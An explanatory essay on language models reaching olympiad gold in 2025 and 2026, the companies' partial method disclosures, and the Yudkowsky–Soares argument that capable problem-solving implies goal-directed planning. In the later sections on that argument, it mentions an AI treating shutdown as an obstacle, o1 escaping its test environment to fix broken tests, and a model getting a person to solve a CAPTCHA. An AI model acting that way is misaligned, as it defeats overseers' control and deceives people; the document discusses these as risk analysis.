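# Olympiad gold by language models without formal verifiers or explicit tree search: what it shows about planning and goals

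## The 2025 olympiad results and the terms needed to discuss them

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for pre-university students. In recent years AI companies have also used its problems to test how well their systems reason. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it) had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. Both models wrote natural-language proofs, meaning proofs in ordinary mathematical prose that a reader has to judge. Google DeepMind's olympiad systems from the year before had relied on software that checks proofs mechanically, and had reached a silver-medal score.

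### The contest and its marking

Each country sends up to six contestants to the IMO. On each of two consecutive days, they have four and a half hours to solve three problems drawn from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants may bring only writing and drawing instruments, and countries should propose only problems that no other competition has used.

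Each solution earns a whole number of points up to seven, so a perfect total is 42. Markers grade the argument, so a correct answer with a gap in its proof loses points. The leaders of the contestant's team and coordinators provided by the host country's organisers mark each script separately. Both use a marking scheme that the Jury, which consists of all the team leaders and a chair, approved before the exam. The leaders and coordinators then meet to agree on a score, and the Jury settles any dispute they cannot.

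At most half of the contestants normally win medals, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. The cutoffs vary with the difficulty of the problems. In 2025 gold required 35 points, equivalent to five perfect solutions out of six. About a tenth of the contestants reached that score, as Dawn (2025) reported, and five of them scored all 42 points.

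### Two scores of 35

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July. Alexander Wei, who led the work, described the system as an experimental model and said it had worked under the rules for human contestants: two sessions of four and a half hours, the official problem statements, no tools and no internet. It solved problems 1 to 5 and produced no solution to problem 6. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists mark each proof independently and settled on a score only when all three agreed. The company did not take part in the IMO's arrangements for AI entrants. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to a version of the contest in Lean, a formal language for proofs, and that OpenAI had declined because it was working on reasoning in prose.

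On Monday 21 July, Google DeepMind announced that its model had solved the same five problems as OpenAI's and also scored 35 points. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that the model worked directly from the official problem descriptions within the time limit, and that IMO coordinators marked its answers by the criteria they apply to students. The survey *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November 2026) still reports that former medallists marked OpenAI's proofs, whereas Google's score is officially certified.

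The difference matters because 35 was exactly the cutoff for gold. One lost point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver, so OpenAI's gold depends on its own markers having found nothing to deduct. The mathematics is less in doubt, because both companies published their proofs for outsiders to read. OpenAI's are terse and oddly worded, while Google's are polished. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a web forum post, one reader who had gone through both companies' answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 thought that all of them would most likely get full marks.

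### What the IMO did and did not certify

Luong and Lockhart state that the IMO confirmed Google's submitted solutions as complete and correct, but that its review did not extend to the system, the processes or the underlying model. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said in remarks carried by the newsletter The Sizzle that the IMO could not validate "the amount of compute used or whether there was any human involvement", or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

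Some people at the contest thought the word "official" claimed too much. The coordinator who wrote the forum post described company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate scripts on the spot. According to the post, real coordination involves confidential marking schemes, the team leaders, and discussion among coordinators to keep marks consistent. The blog post *IMO 2025* (2025) calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best", because consulting a couple of coordinators is different from submitting through channels that all the officials endorse. However, Dolinar publicly confirmed Google's 35 points, so the score probably stands. The complaint still counts against any suggestion that the AI entries were graded the way students' scripts are. The record also has a gap, because companies can keep bad results private, while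 contestants' scores are published even when they get zero on a problem.

Terence Tao, a mathematician who attended the 2025 contest, warned against "overly simplistic apples-to-apples comparisons" between models and contestants. He imagined a team leader who gives the students days instead of hours, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, has all six students work on one problem together, or submits only the best of six solutions and quietly withdraws the team when none is good enough. Students who would miss bronze under exam conditions might reliably win gold under some of these changes. Tao said he had no single company in mind. But a company can easily run many copies of a model on one problem and submit one result, and the contest rules allow human contestants nothing equivalent.

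The 2025 problems were also a poor measure of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that earlier systems could already solve easy-to-medium olympiad problems, and that failure on the one "brutal" problem rules out only extremely rapid progress. In May 2025, two months before the contest, Google had announced that an earlier version of Deep Think had solved a medium-hard problem from the United States olympiad. If Epoch AI is right, the gold medals are little evidence of a jump in skill but better evidence of what kind of system can have that skill, and the useful comparison for that is with 2024.

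### From checked proofs to written reasoning

At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems for 28 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Human experts had to translate the problems into formal languages such as Lean and translate the proofs back. The computation took two to three days.

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so exactly that a program, called a formal verifier, can check the logic of every step. Once a proof has passed, a human reader needs to understand only the terms in the statement of the theorem, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains.

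A verifier also makes explicit tree search practical. In this method, a program outside the model stores partial solutions, scores them, and chooses which to extend and which to abandon. The attempts form a tree because each partial proof allows many possible next steps. A formal verifier accepts or rejects each proposed step at once, so the search wastes little effort on lines that already contain an error. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the strength of the formal systems to this reliable checking, which supplied them with large amounts of training material and let them search among very many possible steps.

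Some AI entrants at the 2025 contest still worked this way and submitted their answers in Lean. Companies pursuing formal proof that summer included the start-up Harmonic and the Chinese company ByteDance, with its Seed-Prover.

OpenAI's and Google's gold-level entries came from reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. On an olympiad problem, the chain of thought might try small cases, guess a pattern, attempt an induction, run into a step that fails and start again. The submitted proof shows almost none of this. OpenAI and Google published their final 2025 proofs but not the chains of thought, so outsiders can check the answers far more easily than they can find out how the models reached them.

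Developers teach models to reason in this way largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Proofs are hard to score. Brown compared IMO problems with those of the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can easily check it. An IMO proof runs to pages and, according to Brown, takes experts hours to grade. Lean can check proofs written in its formal language, but the two gold-level models wrote theirs in prose, so their developers needed another way to score them. The companies have disclosed only part of their method.

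Test-time compute is the computation a system uses while it answers, as opposed to during training. It corresponds only loosely to elapsed time, because many processors can work at once. Nvidia's entry for the 2026 contest used about 4,800 hours of processor time on a nine-hour exam. This is why Dolinar's caveat about compute matters. The 2025 models and the students all worked within the time limit, but that doesn't show how many attempts the models made for each proof they submitted. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, still found the 2025 result much more impressive than the 2024 silver, because a single model had done the work in the allotted time and nobody had translated the problems for it first.

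### The 2026 contest

A gold-level score is no longer remarkable for an AI system. The 2026 contest took place in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July, with a gold cutoff of 29 according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Problems 3 and 6 were the hard ones. Five of the six British contestants scored 0 or 1 on each, though their team came equal eighth of 117. Within days, several parties reported perfect scores for AI, but the quality of their evidence varied widely.

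By then, companies could have their systems' answers officially marked, and some did. Nvidia's researchers report that the IMO's graders gave 30 points to a system with no formal prover or external tools, and they list the marks for each problem. Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social-media company also known as RedNote, each claimed a perfect 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants scored 42. According to *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, the companies received the problems after the students had sat the exam and had to submit answers within a time limit. In the same report, Xiaohongshu says that it was forbidden to intervene and that the organisers graded the answers. According to *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026), Xiaohongshu's model was the lightest of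 a family of three. These accounts rely mainly on the companies' statements and do not establish whether Huawei's or Xiaohongshu's system could run code.

A third group of scores comes from private tests. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 points for each. *Premieră mondială* (2026), in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, reports that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, a detail that much of the press left out. A language model that reads and scores a proof is a model judge, and it can be wrong, so Das's figures deserve less weight than an official mark.

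Two technical reports go further than Das did, but in both the models worked inside agent software, unlike in 2025. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) covers five models on all six problems. A proof earned seven points only if it was complete, and none if any essential step was unproved. A different model from the one that wrote the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed the contest both in its maker's own coding agent and in AutoFyn, the software under test. The choice of software made a large difference to weaker models. GLM 5.2, for example, averaged 20.7 points in its maker's agent and 32.0 in AutoFyn. In *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached full marks with the help of a workflow that reviews and revises its attempts. The baseline was Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Coding agents can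 write and run programs that test thousands of small cases of a conjecture in seconds, which neither the students nor the 2025 models could do.

| System at IMO 2026 | Points | Who marked the proofs | Able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Nemotron system | 30 | Official IMO graders | No |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 | IMO organisers, according to press accounts | Not reported |
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company | Not reported |
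| Four models in Das's test | 42 each | Agents based on Claude | Not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* | 42 | A second model, with three past medallists reviewing | Yes, in its maker's coding agent |
| Kimi K3 in *Humanize Olympiad Agents* | 42 | Private test | Probably, given the coding-agent baseline |

### The claim about planning

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether a system can become very capable without in some sense pursuing goals. The consequentialism claim is that sufficiently capable cognition must involve planning over outcomes, which means representing possible results, working out which steps lead to them, and choosing steps for that reason. If the claim is true, nobody can build a superb mathematician or engineer without machinery for steering toward results, and that machinery might also steer toward results its makers never wanted. Writing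 olympiad proofs is a good test case because the task is hard and has a definite end but doesn't require acting on the world. In the formal systems of 2024, an identifiable part did the planning, a search program that engineers had written. OpenAI and Google describe no such program in what they have published about 2025, and their models had no formal verifier to identify dead ends. Perhaps the models planned inside their own text and internal computations. They may also have solved the problems without planning, or relied more on external procedures than the announcements reveal.

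## What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said about their methods

Most of what outsiders know about the two gold-level systems comes from company announcements, social-media posts and interviews with the researchers. OpenAI's team has said more about the reasoning behind its approach, while Google has named more of the techniques it used. Neither company has explained how its system chose the proofs it submitted.

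### OpenAI's general-purpose model

OpenAI's main claim is that its model was not built specifically for mathematics. Wei credited general advances in reinforcement learning and test-time compute. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very little IMO-specific work" and came from continued training of the company's general-purpose models. Tworek also said the same reinforcement learning system was behind ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks for users, and a model that had just narrowly lost to a human in a programming contest.

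OpenAI did little IMO-specific work, but Brown wrote in a post that appears in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) that the company's progress over the preceding months had involved collecting, curating and training on high-quality mathematical data. He did not say how much of that data consisted of proofs or olympiad problems, but the model probably did not learn to write proofs purely by transfer from other subjects. "General-purpose" is therefore best read as describing the training method.

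The project's short timetable is some evidence for that reading. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, a podcast interview, Wei said that the ideas had started to come together about six months earlier and that the push for the IMO took only a couple of months. The core team was Wei, Brown and Sheryl Hsu, who relied on OpenAI's larger training and infrastructure teams. Brown said the team wanted to avoid repeating his earlier work on programs for poker and the board game Diplomacy, which took years to build and could each do only one thing. Colleagues were sceptical, and about two months before the contest one put the chance of gold below one in three.

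### Scoring proofs during training

Wei's technique, as far as the team has described it, is reinforcement learning on "hard-to-verify" tasks such as prose proofs. In June 2025 Tao still thought that grading long proofs for training would take too much human labour, saying on a podcast that "you can't hire enough humans to grade those" (The Decoder, *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). Wei told Sequoia Capital that early progress on such tasks excited the team because much of the earlier work in reinforcement learning had depended on rewards that a program could verify.

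In the forum thread *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), one commenter objected to Brown's description of proofs as hard to verify, arguing that in principle someone could translate them into a formal language and run a checker. On this view, success with proofs is little evidence of success on messier tasks that have no such check. Others replied that Brown only meant that proofs are much harder to verify than numerical answers. That seems to be what Brown meant, but the objection still applies to OpenAI's hope that the method will work far beyond mathematics. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025), Wei himself said that mathematics is a good proving ground because people can agree on whether a proof is correct more easily than they can agree about poetry.

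OpenAI hasn't disclosed what did the scoring. Hsu came closest when she told Scientific American that the project's contributions included "being able to grade outputs that aren't single answers". After the contest, journalists reported that OpenAI had developed a "universal verifier", a language model that consults various sources to check and grade another model's answers. This report would call that a model judge. On one reading of the press reports, OpenAI gives the judge more computation and information than the model it grades, so that it can stand in for a reliable human marker. The technical details remain unclear, and Wei, Hsu and Brown didn't mention a universal verifier in the two interviews. The press reports are consistent with Hsu's remark but can't establish what trained the olympiad model.

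### Hours of thinking and parallel compute

The olympiad model also spent far more computation on each problem than its predecessors. Brown said that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, thought for seconds and Deep Research, which compiles reports from the web, thought for minutes, whereas this model "thinks for hours". According to Hsu, the team made this increase towards the end of the project and was surprised by the gains. Hsu began to think gold was possible after they ran the model on an internal test set and Wei graded the results himself.

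In his announcement, Wei described progress from school arithmetic problems, which take top human solvers about 0.1 minutes each, through two harder benchmarks (1 and 10 minutes) to the IMO (about 100 minutes). These times don't measure how long the model worked, and OpenAI has given no figure for that beyond "hours" and the limit of four and a half hours per session.

When the session length is fixed, one way to use more computation is to run more of it in parallel. Brown told Sequoia Capital that, besides longer thinking, the team's work "involved scaling up parallel compute" and had a multi-agent component, whose exact techniques he probably couldn't discuss. A multi-agent system uses several copies of a model, or several models, on one task. The copies could work without seeing each other's work, with a choice among their answers at the end. They could also exchange partial results and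 criticise each other, in which case much of the organisation of the work would lie outside any one chain of thought.

Before the contest, Brown described his team's aims in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called the name "multi-agent team" a misnomer because the team was also trying to extend thinking time from about 15 minutes to hours and days. He was interested in models that cooperate and compete, and he thought earlier multi-agent approaches had relied too much on hand-made heuristics. This suggests that the team would have preferred a general procedure to one with olympiad-specific roles, but it doesn't show which procedure they used in July.

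### "No answer" on problem 6

OpenAI ran the model after the contestants had finished, when the problems became public. The team told Sequoia Capital that they entered the problems at around one in the morning. Hsu monitored the systems while Wei read the model's partial progress and checked its proofs by hand, before the outside markers saw them. They don't mention intervening in the run, but no outsider was there to confirm that they didn't.

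Their account also includes a rare description of the model's working text. Brown said he couldn't follow the mathematics but could tell how confident the model was, because it often wrote "good" when it seemed to have solved something and added question marks when it was unsure. Hsu said the team often saw the phrases "seems hard" and "no progress". If the account is accurate, the text included running assessments of each attempt, which a system would need in order to drop bad approaches without an outside program. But Brown couldn't judge whether the model's confidence was justified.

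Problem 6 was the hardest for the model. Hsu said that the team "threw a lot of compute" at it and that the model still returned "no answer". Earlier language models tended to produce a convincing but wrong solution in such cases, and mathematicians had complained to Brown about this. Wei wrote that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and that this ability was one of the early signs that had made the team excited about the research direction. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* points out that a contestant trying to maximise the score would hand in the best incorrect attempt in the hope of partial credit, so the abstention doesn't look like a way to gain marks.

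A system could arrive at "no answer" in at least two ways. The model might conclude in its own working that it had failed, and write that down. Or a separate step might compare many candidate proofs, reject them all and return nothing. Wei prefaced his remark by saying that he would not go into much detail about the setup, so the public record doesn't show which happened. It is also unclear how reliable the behaviour is. Brown gave one other example, a research problem that a Stanford mathematician had been sending him with each new reasoning model. The olympiad model couldn't solve it either, but this time it recognised that it couldn't. Brown claimed only that the model admits ignorance "at least more frequently", and gave no rate.

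Wei said that problem 6, which is in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement), was so hard because there were very many things to try and a very narrow path to a proof. He thought that models do better on problems that need many smaller steps than on those that need a leap of insight. He also said that the model did better in the team's tests on the Putnam, an American university contest that allows less time per problem and demands more knowledge.

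### The style of the proofs and the case against Lean

Wei called the style of the proofs by OpenAI's model "a little atrocious", and the team had not worked hard on readability. According to Brown, they considered having ChatGPT rewrite the proofs, which would have made them easier to read and kept them correct, but published the originals for transparency. Some are five to ten pages long. Ernest Davis, who once placed sixth in the US olympiad, compared them to an informal talk by an unpractised speaker who regularly mutters reassurances about being on the right track. He found Google's proofs smooth enough to paste into a textbook.

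Commenters on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* tried to infer the training method from this style. One guessed that the automatic scorer, which would have read whole proofs during training, rewarded proofs written this way. Another suggestion was that heavily trained models write this way in their chains of thought, and that OpenAI hadn't trained this one to tidy up its final answers. Both guesses are plausible, but neither has direct support from OpenAI.

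The team also explained to Sequoia Capital why it had worked in prose instead of Lean. Brown said that Lean is valuable to mathematicians but has limitations. Wei added that informal reasoning can be applied to much more of the world than people can formalise. When asked whether the result meant that informal checking at scale could match or surpass formal verification, Brown said he wouldn't draw that conclusion. Wei called the two approaches "orthogonal", and Brown expected a general model combined with a formal system to be better than either alone.

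Brown's statement about tools is limited too, because it covers only the contest run, not training. He wrote that OpenAI used no tools and no retrieval (software that looks up documents and adds them to the model's input) "in our IMO eval". The team's comments make it unlikely that Lean played a large part in training, but they don't rule it out.

### Google's Deep Think

Google's entry was an advanced version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini models for difficult problems. Luong and Lockhart describe its central feature as "parallel thinking", which lets the model explore several possible solutions at once and combine them before it answers, instead of following a single chain of thought. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) adds that the model can revise ideas as well as merge them along the way. TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to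 Date* calls this a multi-agent architecture, though that is the outlet's term. Google hasn't published how many lines of reasoning run in parallel, whether they can read one another while they run, or what determines which ideas are kept.

The mention of combining solutions is still informative, because a system that only picks the best of many finished proofs can never do better than its best single attempt, while one that combines them could use a lemma (an intermediate result) from one attempt to complete another. A later section discusses whether either procedure counts as search.

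Google also trained this version with new reinforcement learning techniques that Luong and Lockhart say "can leverage more multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". They don't explain how Google scored the proofs, but they thank about fifty experts for "providing data and evaluations". These experts may have graded proofs for training, written solutions for the model to learn from, or only measured its progress.

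Google also gave Gemini two kinds of help specific to the task. It provided "access to a curated corpus of high-quality solutions" and included general hints about approaching IMO problems in the model's instructions. The corpus could have been training material, but Luong and Lockhart list it with the instructions and separately from the training, which suggests that the model could consult it during the exam. That would have given Gemini an advantage over the contestants and made its run different from OpenAI's, which used no retrieval. Still, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* describes the specialised help as orders of magnitude less than the preparation a human competitor puts in, which is fair.

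Other versions of Gemini give a rough idea of how much these additions mattered. The Decoder reported that the testing site MathArena gave the 2025 problems to several public models, selecting the best of 32 attempts. The top scorer, the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 points, below the 19 needed for bronze. The faster Deep Think that Google later sold to subscribers reached bronze level in the company's internal tests, while the gold-level version "takes hours". These comparisons can't separate the effect of thinking time from that of training, and the markers differed, but they suggest that taking the best of a few dozen attempts by a standard model was not enough for a medal in mid-2025.

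Google's announcement does not describe what Deep Think did on problem 6. Luong and Lockhart, like Brown, expect formal methods to remain useful, and they write that Google is continuing to develop AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry.

### Tao's caution and the missing details

Tao's warning about comparing models with contestants rests on a more general point he made in July 2025, that the capability of current AI is not a single quantity. He wrote that it can vary by several orders of magnitude with the resources and assistance a tool receives and with how people report the results. His imagined team leader could also hand out textbooks and calculators, prompt students towards promising approaches, or step in when one of them spends too long on a dead end. In the variant closest to large-scale computing, the leader puts the students in a machine where months or years pass while the exam clock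 counts four and a half hours.

The companies' statements cover several items on Tao's list. Google supplied hints, though it describes them as general. Both systems did work in parallel, and Google's combined partial ideas, much as a team of students would if they could talk during the exam. Scientific American notes that models often use a "best-of-n" strategy, in which they write several solutions, grade them and submit the strongest. Neither company has confirmed or denied doing exactly this. Tao said he would not comment on self-reported results whose methodology the companies had not disclosed before the contest.

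*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts Tao's objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one model with another. Almost all high-school students would still score zero with nearly every one of these advantages, and a company can run many copies in parallel in ordinary use too. This is a good argument that the systems can do difficult mathematics, but it tells us less about planning. If a system wrote thousands of proofs and a separate judge discarded nearly all of them, much of the rejection of bad ideas happened outside the model's reasoning. If it wrote only a handful, the model must have rejected most of its bad ideas in its chain of thought.

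Later statements have not supplied the missing details. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked OpenAI how the model's architecture differed from its predecessors', what each problem cost and what kind of data OpenAI had trained it on, but The Decoder reported that OpenAI did not disclose these details. Hsu said the methods were not in GPT-5, which OpenAI released soon after the contest. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model* reports that Tworek later promised the new version within months. He told Marcus that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model and that this one would fix only some of the limitations of language models, but he didn't explain the method.

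| Detail of the 2025 system | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Number of samples | Unknown; Brown confirms parallel compute | Unknown; several solutions explored at once |
| Selection rule | Unknown; the system could return "no answer" | Unknown; the model combines solutions before answering |
| Judge inside the system | Unknown | Unknown |
| Training reward | Reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks; scoring method unknown, with press reports of a model judge | Reinforcement learning with theorem-proving data; scoring method unknown |
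| Hints | None mentioned; no retrieval during the contest run | General hints in the instructions and access to a corpus of solutions; neither published |
| Compute | Hours of thinking, run in parallel; amount and cost unknown | Hours of thinking, run in parallel; amount and cost unknown |

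## The view that solving such problems requires planning toward a goal

People who hold the consequentialism claim argue from the difficulty of the task. They think anything that reliably solves hard enough problems is choosing steps based on where they lead, whatever its makers meant to build. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on how OpenAI and Google chose which proofs to submit.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this at length in an online chat in September 2021. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and thinks making such AI safe is extremely difficult. Ngo thought developers might build systems that understand the world much better than people do but are much less "agentic", by which he roughly meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over long periods.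 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the institute, moderated and later wrote his own account of the argument.

In this debate, "consequentialism" means producing outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, not the moral theory that judges acts by their results. Yudkowsky asked people summarising his chat with Ngo not to present any one point as his main idea, because what he said depended on what Ngo doubted. He never listed the steps of his argument, but his replies and Soares's later writing can be arranged into six.

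### The argument step by step

1. Hard problems allow far too many moves to try them all. Yudkowsky describes such problems as searches. There is a space of possible inputs, a function that turns each input into a result, and another function that scores the result, and the task is to find an input that scores high. In engineering, the inputs might be designs and the laws of physics supply the results. In an olympiad the inputs are texts, and a text scores high if it proves the theorem. With ten plausible options at each of thirty steps, there are 10<sup>30</sup> possible sequences, and nearly all of them prove nothing. This is true of proofs and of action in the world.

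2. Success therefore takes steps chosen for where they lead. Mathematicians prove smaller results because they need them for the theorem. The pieces also have to fit together. Yudkowsky's example is a long stretch of correct reasoning about arithmetic, in which many separate thoughts end in a statement that is still true and still about numbers. He compares this to the photons in a laser, which all travel the same way although nothing enforces the overall pattern at every point. This too covers both proofs and the world.

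3. It doesn't matter what does the choosing. Yudkowsky imagines a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, yet its outputs would be as dangerous as those of a superintelligence that wanted paperclips. In Soares's phrase, the consequentialism is "in the plan, not the cognition". A plan that would make its user rich in almost any circumstances must include ways of getting back on course, whoever or whatever wrote it. This step is mainly about the world. A finished proof needs no such corrections because nothing interferes with it, although the process that found the proof may have needed many.

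4. Anything that reliably reaches a result despite obstacles behaves as if it wanted that result. Soares makes this claim about long tasks in a large and surprising world. It extends to closed domains such as chess, and arguably to proofs, where the obstacles are approaches that fail.

5. The skills involved carry over to other ends. Yudkowsky says it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones. Training for red cars produces the ability to drive blue cars, whether or not the system ever drives one. Likewise, he thinks, people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for chipping stone tools and dealing with other people. This is the step that takes the argument from proofs to the world.

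6. A trained system may pursue an end its makers did not choose. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans wanted food, warmth and admiration, then invented birth control. A system that is good at getting round obstacles might also treat an attempt to switch it off as one more obstacle. This step is entirely about the world.

Someone can accept that finding a proof takes directed search and still doubt that the skill would transfer outside mathematics, so much depends on whether the car comparison is a good one. Yudkowsky's evidence for it is suggestive. People can design cars even though the human brain has a region for vision but none for car design. In an earlier debate, Yudkowsky argued against the economist Robin Hanson's view that AI would need separate training for many specific domains, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, then generalised across subjects even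 more than Yudkowsky had predicted. But Yudkowsky also said he had never found a way to convey the deeper reasons, and that people might need something like homework exercises to see them. Ngo replied that there is also a bias in the other direction, because people who don't know how different abilities work tend to lump them together. A later essay, *Without fundamental advances misalignment and catastrophe*, tries to supply more of the reasoning, and its opening sections argue that the consequentialist framework fits any agent that generalises in certain ways.

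Yudkowsky himself also doesn't claim that planning toward a goal is necessary. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI able to solve very difficult tasks will need a general and flexible search, Yudkowsky objected that "very little is universally necessary over the design space". He thinks that someone with enough knowledge could build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. His claim is about what current methods are likely to produce first if nobody does the difficult extra work of preventing it. A single counterexample would therefore be only modest evidence against his claim, though it would refute a claim of necessity.

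### Why training might push in this direction

Yudkowsky's example of a cat helps explain how a system could aim at a result without containing a separate planner. When a cat misses a mouse, the failure may adjust many small parts of its brain. Those parts later respond by something like looking up a pattern, with no obvious search at that moment, but their responses are all directed at catching the mouse because past failures shaped them. He accepted that this makes it hard to find the consequentialist part of a cat by looking for brain regions that run searches.

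Reinforcement learning on proofs resembles the way a cat learns to hunt, since failed attempts change the model much as missed mice change the cat. If the comparison holds, a reasoning model could have habits that lead toward finished proofs even when its chain of thought shows no sign of weighing alternatives. Such a chain of thought would then not refute the view that solving these problems requires planning toward a goal, but the view would also be harder to test.

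Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues for a related conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He thinks AIs that only answer questions and leave every action to people, a restriction some propose for safety, will be less intelligent and less valuable than agents that act on their own and learn how to learn, because "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems". On this view, deciding which lemma to try on an olympiad problem, and how long to keep at it, would already be a series of actions that a system can learn to take well. Both gold-level models learned partly by reinforcement learning, so they fit his description of agents better than GPT-3 did, though their actions affected only their own working.

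Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the theme in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Aren't AIs just tools?*, states that AIs tend to become more driven and agent-like as training makes them more effective. Yudkowsky and Soares expect more of this as developers train AIs on harder problems. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 getting out of its test environment to fix broken tests, and another OpenAI model that thought up a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out programs. In both cases the model was getting around obstacles in the world of computers and people. The examples support the general pattern, but neither shows that practice on proofs produces it. The page also says that companies are trying to make AI more agentic because their customers want it. This is a second reason capability and agency might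 rise together, and it has nothing to do with the nature of thought.

### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Soares's 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* defines an AI as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He uses an example from Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals without knowing how it works.

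A strong chess program meets the definition in a limited way, because it steers the board toward checkmate and wins however its opponent moves, as if checkmate were its goal. Soares wrote the essay for people asking when those who had expected agents would admit that language models hadn't turned out to want much. He replied that language models also did badly on long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and that the two facts are more or less the same. To succeed at such tasks, a system must keep returning to its target after each surprise, which he counts as wanting.

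He makes no claim about feelings, or about whether anything inside the AI resembles a person's desire. Wanting in his sense comes in degrees, so an AI can be partly goal-oriented. His definition also doesn't imply that the AI wants what its training rewarded. He thinks the AI's actual target is very unlikely to be exactly the intended one and will probably be a messy mix of things that accompanied it during training.

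Soares calls his point vague and almost tautological. A reviewer writing below the essay agrees that it is correct, but finds it obvious and thinks the essay ignores known reasons for hope, such as an AI that wants to reach a distant goal but wants more strongly to act with integrity. If steering reliably to a result is the same as wanting it, then a model that solves many hard problems wants solutions by definition, and the gold medals add no evidence for that claim. The prediction that the same system would steer around people who got in its way could be false, but solving olympiad problems doesn't test it, because nobody is in the way.

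The definition helps sort out what the 2025 models were steering toward. OpenAI's model returned "no answer" on problem 6, which fits a system aimed at correct proofs, or at not submitting wrong ones, better than one aimed at points. But a separate step outside the model might have rejected its attempts, in which case the target belongs to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

### What Yudkowsky said about theorem provers

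Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. It didn't, and Yudkowsky allowed that a superhuman prover of formal theorems might not be agentic. He said he would be extremely interested in a formal proof that could protect the world from other AIs, but he knew of none.

He gave the example of the abc conjecture, a problem in number theory whose claimed proof is disputed. He thought someone might build a "shallow" system that proved it, meaning one that had memorised a great many simple patterns of proof through self-play. Such a system would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but it would make up for that with the breadth of its memory and the depth of its search. He wasn't sure this would work.

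But in the same discussion he said that "human math is very much about goals". In his view, an AI mathematician that worked more like GPT-3 in its opaque numerical parts would still need an outer framework to direct the search. He compared this framework to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess and Go program, which explores possible continuations before each move. He thought such a prover could be much easier to build safely because the framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, but he added that reality might prove him wrong.

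He conceded a difference of degree. He expected skill at theorem proving to spread into dangerous abilities more slowly than other skills would, especially if developers kept the search separate from the pattern recognition, but he warned that this was not a general method for making AI safe. He thought a system at the level of an unintelligent human, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

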